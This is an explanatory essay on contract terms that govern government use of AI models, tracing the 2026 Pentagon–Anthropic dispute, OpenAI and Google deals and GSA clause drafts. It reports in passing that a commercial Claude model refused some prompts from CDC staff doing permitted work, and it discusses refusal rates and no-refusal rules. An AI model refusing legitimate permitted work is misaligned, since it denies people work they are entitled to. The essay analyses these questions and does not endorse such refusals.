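# Who Decides How an AI System May Be Used: Lawful-Use Clauses and Vendor-Defined Limits

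## How AI vendors restrict use, and how the two designs came into conflict

Companies that sell access to AI models set terms for how customers may use them, and these terms follow two main designs. A lawful-use clause lets the customer use the system for any lawful purpose and leaves the initial judgment of what is lawful to the customer. A vendor-defined limit is a restriction that the vendor writes and interprets, and it can forbid lawful uses. The two designs came into conflict in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) broke with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, over the terms for military use of Claude.

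Suppose a military intelligence analyst asks a model to combine the government's lawfully obtained records on several million Americans into a profile of each person. A government lawyer might well conclude that no law forbids this. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" implies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, that the government regards domestic mass surveillance as sometimes legal. Anthropic wanted to rule it out even where it is legal. Its position was that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the Northern District of California, the federal trial court that heard one of the company's lawsuits. A lawful-use clause lets the analyst go ahead once the Pentagon's lawyers are satisfied,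 whereas under a vendor-defined limit on mass surveillance the same request can breach the contract even if the lawyers are confident it is legal.

### Usage policies

Vendors usually write their limits into a usage policy, a list of forbidden and permitted uses. OpenAI and its competitors, for instance, bar the public from using their models to develop weapons of mass destruction. The policy binds customers only because they accept it as a term of the contract. A forbidden use is then a breach, which gives the vendor whatever remedies the contract provides.

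A vendor can set different limits for different customers. By January 2026, Anthropic had a separate policy for the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon, and it was looser than the commercial one. According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These were Anthropic's red lines, uses it said it would not allow under any contract.

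Vendors can also change or drop their limits unless the contract fixes the wording. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban a year later, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

### Contract, technical controls and law

Contracts, technical controls and the law can each limit what a customer does with an AI system. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and they can add a safety stack of classifiers, filters and monitoring that detect or block a use. A refusal can come from the model's training or from a filter. The law applies whatever the contract and the software permit. Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that the Fourth Amendment (which restricts searches and seizures) and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance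 Act constrain the US government regardless of its agreements with vendors.

The three often don't match. Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic built for national-security customers, came with contractual prohibitions that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Its monitoring recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. A Pentagon user could have broken the contract without being stopped.

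OpenAI's first arrangement for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform, had the opposite mismatch. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails. ChatGPT could therefore refuse a soldier's request that the contract allowed. Something similar had happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the staff's prompts. The agency was using a model built for the general public; no one had decided to restrict its work. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

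So a customer that wants every lawful use has to negotiate how the model behaves as well as the contract's terms, and the Pentagon seems to have tried. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract papers that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and that OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, although its lawyer had at first confirmed that the papers were the signed version.

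### How a model reaches the customer

In the simplest case, the customer signs with the developer and uses the developer's service. A customer can also rent the model from a cloud provider, which runs it in its own data centers alongside the customer's other software. Or the customer can buy from an integrator, a company that builds another company's model into its own product. The main example here is the data-analysis firm Palantir. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that Claude was in use on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. According to Brianna Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Claude also reaches the British Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir.

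Each company in the chain adds a contract. When Claude runs inside Maven, the developer has a commercial agreement with the integrator, and the integrator has its own agreement with the government. It was the Pentagon's platform partners that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for defense work. Tillipman warns that a developer's direct agreement with the government may therefore not settle how its model is used in the field, because the relevant terms can be in the integrator's contract. Suppliers closer to the original developer can also generally provide more information, as the Pentagon acknowledged in its October 2026 guidance on buying language models that satisfy the administration's rules against ideological bias (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

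All of these routes are harder to use on a classified network, because the Pentagon closes such networks to outsiders and the vendor cannot monitor use as it would with an ordinary customer. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to its models once they were running on a national-security system. OpenAI argues that it avoided this weakness by deploying only in the cloud, continuing to run its own safety stack and keeping security-cleared employees involved.

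### Two kinds of government contract

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts, which supplies default clauses and a default process for disputes. It also gives the government powers that ordinary customers lack, such as the right to order changes to the work and the right to end a contract even though the contractor has done nothing wrong, known as termination for convenience. In return, the contractor gets certain protections, including those of the Contract Disputes Act. But as Tillipman explains, a contractor that disagrees with the government must typically keep performing and seek relief afterwards, usually money. A vendor that objected to some use of its model could therefore pursue a claim, but probably long after the use had taken place.

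That regulation does not cover other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses to commission prototypes quickly. The two sides negotiate the terms it would otherwise supply. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply either, so the parties can choose whether to include a similar dispute procedure, termination rights and remedies. If an agreement bans a use but does not specify who decides whether a given case falls under the ban, no standard clause fills the gap. The exact text therefore matters more than in an ordinary federal contract, and the public has seen little of it.

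### From the 2025 awards to the May 2026 agreements

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The money was for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task in several steps instead of answering a single question. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* identifies all four awards as two-year "other transaction agreements". The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, which show that the companies also agreed to brief the Pentagon on AI strategy and to join it in simulated crisis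 exercises.

Rosen writes that the administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it made the award, and the court record supports this. A Pentagon agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with the restrictions in place, after 18 months of vetting.

The conflict began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two red lines. Semafor reported that Google and xAI accepted the clause and also removed some restrictions from the models themselves. From early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged draft language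 by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

While they were still trading drafts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand general policy. His memorandum of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy, is mostly about speed. It calls for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend.

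Two sentences near the end deal with vendors' limits. In the first, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the second, he gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, which ran out on 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The first order goes further than contract wording because it governs which models the Pentagon may use at all, and Tillipman reads it as covering technical guardrails and refusals too. On that reading, a vendor could sign the clause and still fail to meet the first order's requirement because its model declined lawful requests.

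The memorandum bound Pentagon officials, not Anthropic, but it left them little room to grant an exception. By March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had followed the same approach and proposed a similar requirement for civilian contracts.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused an ultimatum to accept "all lawful uses" by that afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. Accounts differ on which deal the talks failed over. The court's account begins with GenAI.mil, while The Intercept says the talks collapsed over a follow-up agreement for classified networks. Both describe the same disagreement over the two red lines.

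OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day. It accepted the lawful-use language with a set of safeguards, then announced amendments within days, after a public backlash. In March Tillipman could not tell what kind of contract it was, because OpenAI had not said. The papers released in September suggest that it was part of an other transaction agreement, because the document dated 27 February amends the prototype deal of July 2025.

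Google followed in April with a deal that allows the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The clause is much the same as OpenAI's, but Google reportedly gave up more, so the two companies may be supplying rather different products. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to an earlier report cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

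In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, the startup Reflection, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not Anthropic. Michael told CNBC that the department had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

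By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The courts have split. The Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August, but on 25 September a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 20 November Morse judged it likely that the full appeals court would rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

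## What the clauses say

The public knows about the Pentagon's AI contracts only from one company's excerpts, press leaks, a court ruling and redacted papers. The civilian side is easier to study because the General Services Administration (GSA) published both the draft and final versions of its contract clause. Small differences in wording matter a great deal in all of these texts. A ban on "unconstrained" monitoring covers much less than a ban on all monitoring, and a ban that applies only where the law already requires it adds very little.

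### OpenAI's terms of 28 February

OpenAI published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the day after it reached the deal. The excerpt permits the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". But it doesn't name the protocols or specify who decides which ones are well established, and the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, so it would be hard to hold the Pentagon to these terms.

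The ban on autonomous weapons is conditional. The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Suppose the Pentagon wants the model to direct a drone that chooses its own targets. If department policy requires a human to approve each strike, leaving the human out breaches both the policy and the contract. If no law, regulation, or policy requires human control, this clause does not prohibit the use. Because the Pentagon writes department policy, it could narrow the ban on its own unless another term of the contract prevents that.

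Likewise, the Pentagon may not hand other high-stakes decisions to the system if they already need a human's approval under the same authorities. The excerpt also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons before deployment. That rule covers how to prepare such a weapon, on the assumption that the Pentagon may field one.

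For intelligence work, the terms cite Executive Order 12333 (the presidential order that governs much of US intelligence collection), the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the National Security Act, and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The terms ban "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information".

Each part of that phrase narrows the ban. "U.S. persons" is a term from surveillance law that mainly means citizens and permanent residents, so a tourist or foreign student would usually fall outside it. Monitoring that follows some internal rule is arguably constrained, however many people it covers. "Private information" might not include information that anyone can buy from a data broker. The ban also applies only "as consistent with these authorities", which ties it to law the Pentagon must already follow. The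 last sentence bars using the system for domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police.

As of 28 February, the published terms banned almost nothing that the law or the Pentagon's own policy allowed. OpenAI's public red lines are much broader. One of them, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", has no conditions. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects these red lines, but the published sentences on weapons and high-stakes decisions don't go that far. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to cover the difference, chiefly supplying the model only through the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself.

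### The additions of 2 March

The language that OpenAI and the Pentagon added on 2 March is stronger. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban doesn't contain the words "unconstrained" or "mass". Omitting "mass" makes it wider on that point than OpenAI's own red line, which covers only mass surveillance. Another sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that the ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought on the market. US agencies have bought such data without warrants, so the ban seems to forbid something the law allows. It is the closest OpenAI's published terms come to a vendor-defined limit, although the two sides wrote it together.

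How much the clause forbids depends partly on the word "intentionally". An analyst who uses the model to analyze foreign communications and also picks up Americans' messages has arguably not surveilled Americans intentionally. The clause probably needs some such word, because no intelligence service can promise that an American's name will never turn up in a foreign file. But the word makes a breach depend on the purpose of a request, which isn't always clear from the request itself.

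The ban also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which has two plausible readings. It could mean that the Pentagon accepts the ban, which happens to fit existing law, or that the Pentagon will avoid only the surveillance that existing law prohibits. The second reading would make the mention of commercially bought data almost pointless, and lawyers usually try to avoid readings that make words pointless. But the sentence about bought data begins "For the avoidance of doubt", which normally introduces a clarification, and a government lawyer could argue that a clarification can't ban more than the sentence it clarifies.

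OpenAI's explanation doesn't resolve this. OpenAI says that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract makes explicit that lawful use doesn't include it. But if the surveillance is banned because it is illegal, the Pentagon's view of the law still determines what the ban covers.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. This could matter more than any of the wording above, because it excludes whole organizations instead of forbidding particular acts. But OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" this commitment, which doesn't appear in the new contract language OpenAI quotes. It may be a contract term or only an assurance.

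### Does the contract freeze the law?

A contract that relies on outside law becomes weaker if that law is weakened. OpenAI says it dealt with this by referring to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must meet today's standards even if Congress or the Pentagon later relaxes them.

The published wording only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09 with a date, 25 January 2023, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the Pentagon must keep to the testing rule in that version. The statutes are also cited with years, but those are the years of enactment and are part of the statutes' names. Congress has amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 many times, and a lawyer who cites it normally means the act as amended.

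Other references to law and policy have no date. "Applicable law" would ordinarily mean the law in force when the Pentagon uses the system. The ban on directing autonomous weapons depends on what "Department policy requires", so if the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control, the natural reading is that the ban would narrow too. The rest of the contract could contain a sentence that fixes the law at the date of signing, but OpenAI hasn't published one, which is odd because it would show that later changes don't apply.

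The excerpts also do not specify who interprets the terms. Under the lawful-use clause, the Pentagon first judges whether a use is lawful, and OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated it. Changing the text seems to require both sides to agree, as they did on 2 March.

### The contract papers released in September

The Intercept obtained documents on the July 2025 awards and their later amendments, many of them heavily redacted by the government. They contain more about the work the companies agreed to do than about the limits on it. The stated aim of the prototypes is to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four companies, including Anthropic, agreed to refine their models for problems in areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

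Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the papers cast "some doubt" on the companies' supposed contractual limits. Her comment seems fair about how closely the companies work with the military. The papers are weaker evidence that Anthropic had contradicted its red lines, because "autonomous systems" could include a supply vehicle or a network-defense tool, while Anthropic's ban concerned lethal systems.

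Only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's of 27 February, reflects a deployment on classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. The government redacted all of its "System Oversight" section. The Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the comparison doesn't yet show that OpenAI negotiated oversight that its competitors lack. The government also withheld the descriptions of products added by amendment, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The released documents therefore add little to the wording OpenAI had already published, apart from the disputed line about refusal rates.

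### Google's reported terms

There is less evidence for Google's terms. The phrase "any lawful government purpose" comes from a single anonymous source quoted by The Information, a technology news site. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that Google had not confirmed the deal by the time of publication and had never confirmed the specific terms of its AI work for the Pentagon.

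The Next Web says the agreement has no carve-outs of the kind Anthropic wanted. Other press reports quote a passage about what the system "should not be used for". Both accounts could be right, because "should not" is weak language for a contract. Drafters normally write "shall not" or "will not" to create a duty, as OpenAI's terms do. A court could treat "should not" as a statement of what the parties expect, in which case Google could not enforce it.

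The reported terms also deny Google any right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. So even if the "should not" passage did create a duty, Google couldn't use it to stop an operation that the government considered lawful. Google's duty to adjust its filters on request also suggests that the government decides which uses are allowed. If the reports are accurate, this contract gives the Pentagon interpretive authority, meaning the power to decide whether a doubtful use falls inside or outside a clause. OpenAI's contract is less clear about who has that authority.

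### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's suppliers was fairly permissive apart from two bans, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare. As the Northern District of California summarized them, the bans had no exception for lawful uses. A change in Pentagon policy would not have altered them.

Bans like these avoid the problem of changing law, but they depend heavily on definitions. Someone has to decide how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass", and whether analyzing records the government already holds counts too. Accounts of the weapons ban also differ. The court wrote of lethal autonomous warfare, The Next Web describes a ban on fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and The Intercept refers simply to autonomous weapons. A drone that flies and fires by itself while a soldier watches, ready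 to call it off, would be banned under The Intercept's version but probably not under The Next Web's. Under a vendor-defined limit, the vendor makes the first decision on such a case because it wrote the words, and Anthropic could also loosen its own policy.

OpenAI says its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". Going by the wording alone, that is doubtful. OpenAI does cover an additional subject, high-stakes automated decisions. But its published ban on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control, and Anthropic's has no such condition. OpenAI's better argument is about the technical safeguards around its models, which are separate from what the contract forbids.

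### Commercial terms

Ordinary customers have much less say than the Pentagon. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its model from an AI provider through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. It accepts the provider's terms by clicking a button, under a "non-negotiable click-through API agreement."

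The vendor can usually change these terms more easily than the customer can. A customer that chose OpenAI or Google for their former bans on military uses (Google's also covered surveillance) would have lost those bans without agreeing to the change.

Vendors also control the product the policy applies to. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of its Sonnet model. A replacement model may refuse different requests than the old one did, so a customer's permitted uses can change in practice even if the text of the usage policy stays the same.

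### The GSA's March draft

On 6 March 2026 the GSA proposed to reverse this balance for civilian agencies. Its draft clause, 552.239-7001, was meant for the Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies buy commercial products. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) combined three powerful terms.

The contractor had to grant the government an irrevocable license to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, so it could not withdraw the license over a use it objected to. The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would take precedence over any conflicting policies or commercial terms of the contractor or the company that supplied its model. Baker Botts reads these terms as overriding vendors'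 safety policies, which seems right.

Under an exception to the GSA's ban on refusals, vendors would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the rule would therefore have affected filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is in use, insofar as they went beyond what the law requires. This could have produced odd results. If two vendors had the same policy against helping with some lawful task, but one had trained its model to decline while the other had put a filter in front of a more compliant model, only the second would have had to change anything.

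The same draft also required a contractor to notify the government within seven days of finding that a change to its service had weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", among other things. The government apparently wanted to know when a vendor's protections got worse, while also forbidding the system to refuse requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies.

The draft gave the government strong remedies and the contractor few. The government could suspend use of the system until the contractor had resolved "performance issues" to the government's satisfaction. If the government terminated the contract because the system broke the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles", the contractor had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs. The clause did not entitle the contractor to written notice and a chance to fix the problem ("cure") first.

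Contractors were also responsible for their suppliers' compliance. The 200-person company in Baker Botts' example would have been responsible for an AI provider whose terms it had no power to negotiate. If that provider's policy forbade some lawful use, the company would have had to follow the policy while also supplying the government with a system that didn't refuse that use.

But the draft did leave some room for vendors' limits. Its last paragraph let the parties agree to revise several sections when an agency placed an order, including the section with the license and the no-refusal rule. A vendor with enough bargaining power could have asked for an exception, but the agency had no obligation to agree. The parties also could not revise the paragraph that put the clause above the vendor's own terms.

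### The June revision

The GSA removed the draft from its next Schedule update and extended the comment period from 20 March to 3 April after industry requests, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). On 17 June, the GSA announced a different clause under the same number. Its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), describes a clause about protecting data in large language models and gives 3 August as the deadline for comments.

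*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the GSA's June draft dropped the no-refusal rule and the license for any lawful purpose, and limited the government's license to the scope of the contract. The two dropped terms were the ones aimed most directly at vendors' policies. An agency might, for example, buy a model to summarize public comments and then decide to use it to investigate people. Under the March draft the agency needed only a lawful purpose, while the June draft also required it to consider whether it had bought the system for that use.

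According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft would also require the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to correct the problem before terminating a contract for cause. It would cap the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that, after these changes, there were still objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the Unbiased AI Principles. Vendors' freedom to set their own usage limits was no longer the main complaint, presumably because the GSA had already removed the terms that threatened it most.

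### The final clause

The GSA issued the final clause at the end of September and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The GSA introduced the clause through a class deviation, which lets an agency change its own purchasing rules before completing a formal rulemaking. The clause stays in force until the GSA rescinds it or goes through that rulemaking, which will include another round of public comments.

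The final clause keeps the March version's precedence rule. When the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting contractor policies and terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking or simply by browsing a site, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The override matters only where there is a conflict. Under the March version, a vendor's ban on a lawful use conflicted with both the license and the no-refusal rule. The final clause lacks those two terms, so a usage policy that bans surveillance may not conflict with anything in it, and the contractor could keep the ban.

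That depends on whether the GSA kept the June license. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) covers the main changes and doesn't mention a return of the lawful-purpose license or the no-refusal rule. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, called the final text a "really scaled-back version." Bringing back the March terms would have been major news, so they probably stayed out. Will's account doesn't mention the June right to notice and cure either, but a reporter could easily leave out this smaller detail, so the omission is weak evidence that contractors lost the right.

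The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the March and June drafts tied suspension to unresolved performance issues. After a termination for cause, the contractor owes decommissioning costs of no more than 25% of the affected order's value.

Most of the notice duties fall on the contractor. It must report a material weakening of guardrails or behavioral constraints within seven days of identifying it, and a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. Zava notes that if another company's decision to retire a model affects the service, the contractor must report that decision within five business days of hearing about it. This last rule accounts for integrators that may have no control over the model inside their product.

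The clause also binds fewer of the companies behind that product. Contractors must pass its requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that licenses its model to an integrator but never handles the data may fall outside the clause. The developer's usage policy could still bind the integrator under their private contract, even though the integrator can't enforce conflicting terms against the government.

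The government kept some room to set its own standards, and may test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, told Will that the phrase about ideological content could mean very different things to different people. Her concern resembles the usual complaint about vendor-defined limits, that one side writes a vague standard and then interprets it, except that here the customer does this instead of the vendor.

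### The texts side by side

| Text | Permits | Forbids or overrides | Outside law | Who interprets and changes it | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 28 February | "All lawful purposes" | Directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control; "unconstrained" monitoring of U.S. persons | Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes, Executive Order 12333, Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon judges lawfulness first; changes appear to need both sides | Company excerpts; contract papers with oversight section redacted |
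| OpenAI, 2 March additions | No new permission | "Intentional" domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including with bought data | Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes | As above | Company excerpts |
| Google, April | "Any lawful government purpose" | Lists what the system "should not be used for" | None reported | Pentagon; Google has no veto | Press reports only |
| Anthropic's government policy | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | None reported | Anthropic | Court summary; redacted 2025 contract |
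| Commercial policies | Uses the vendor hasn't banned | Varies by vendor | Varies | Vendor | Published |
| GSA, March draft | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Refusals based on vendor policy; conflicting vendor terms | General reference to lawful purposes | Government; parties could revise the license in an order | Published |
| GSA, June draft | Use within the contract's scope | No-refusal rule dropped; notice and cure added | Not central to the license | GSA, after comments | Published |
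| GSA, final clause | No reported return of the March license | Conflicting vendor terms | Not central to the reported changes | Government may suspend "at any time"; GSA may rescind or codify | Published |

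## The case for deferring to the customer's law

Supporters of lawful-use clauses think the law should determine what a customer may do with an AI system, without further limits from the supplier. Their arguments concern who has the authority to limit force and surveillance, whether a commander can depend on the system, how a large customer can work with many suppliers, and how much the law already forbids. Pentagon officials developed most of these arguments during the dispute with Anthropic, so most of the examples are military.

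### Democratic authority

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued in February 2026, while the Pentagon was still negotiating, that it is "not democratic" for one company to dictate policies that go beyond what Congress has passed. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

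The premise is that in a democracy, decisions about force and surveillance belong to officials whom voters can remove and courts can check. A vendor's executives are not such officials, so on this view they have no right to forbid what the law allows, and the vendor should supply its product for every lawful purpose. Hegseth made a similar argument the day he announced Anthropic's designation, writing that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, supported the government in court on similar grounds. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, the institute's chief legal affairs officer, Leigh Ann O'Neill (2026), argued that operational control can't rest with "a private permission structure".

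This argument should make some of Anthropic's sympathizers uncomfortable. The podcast host Robert Wiblin notes that people in AI safety, himself included, argued for years that the most advanced AI is too important and dangerous to leave entirely to private companies. It would be odd for them to want one company's leaders to write the rules for military AI.

But the authority to decide what the military may do doesn't include a right to any particular supplier's help. Congress has passed no law that obliges AI companies to sell for every lawful purpose, and Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule is a purchasing policy. If a company declines to sell for some purpose, the military is still free to pursue it with other tools. Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar told the appeals court in May that the government could simply choose not to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical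 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth had made a similar point at a meeting on 24 February, when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Pentagon's best reply is that other vendors weren't yet available where it needed them. Claude was the only frontier language model authorized for classified networks at the time, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI use*. A refusal by the only supplier works much like a rule, at least until the buyer finds a replacement. This reply was fairly strong in February but much weaker by May, when eight companies had agreed to supply classified networks.

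The government also has a legal route for emergencies. At the February meeting, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. It's unclear whether the act allows this. But if the argument is that elected officials should decide, using a power Congress granted, within whatever limits Congress set, fits it better than requiring all vendors to accept the customer's terms.

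### Is a usage limit an operational veto?

After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about Claude's part in the raid. Michael later described his alarm on a podcast, asking "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight (Fortune, 2026).

One argument for deferring to the customer's law is that commanders need to know before an operation that their tools will work throughout it. A supplier that keeps a say over how the military uses its product may object halfway through, when it is too late to switch. On this view, the Pentagon should rely only on suppliers that have given up any say over lawful uses. A Justice Department lawyer told the appeals court in May that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto". The White House's *National Security Presidential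 Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump in June, orders national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity" can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on.

A veto blocks a particular decision that someone else has made. Declining in advance to sell for a purpose is different, because the buyer knows about the gap when it signs and can fill it with another product. Anthropic described its position as the second of these. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) supported all lawful national-security uses apart from two exceptions, and Amodei had written a day earlier that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Anthropic also could not have stopped one, because it had no access to Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems.

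The main evidence for a veto is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had asked about a hypersonic missile attack that left 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human to aim. He said Anthropic's team replied that this might be an exception, but that he should call each time he needed one. Anthropic has called this account "patently false", while Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm it.

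Even if Michael is right that a phone call is useless with 90 seconds left and that Anthropic would have been approving individual operations, the call would have loosened the ban, because without it the ban would have had no exceptions. A sensible commander would treat Claude as unavailable for missile defense and buy another system. That drawback could be a good reason to choose another vendor, but the commander would know about it in advance.

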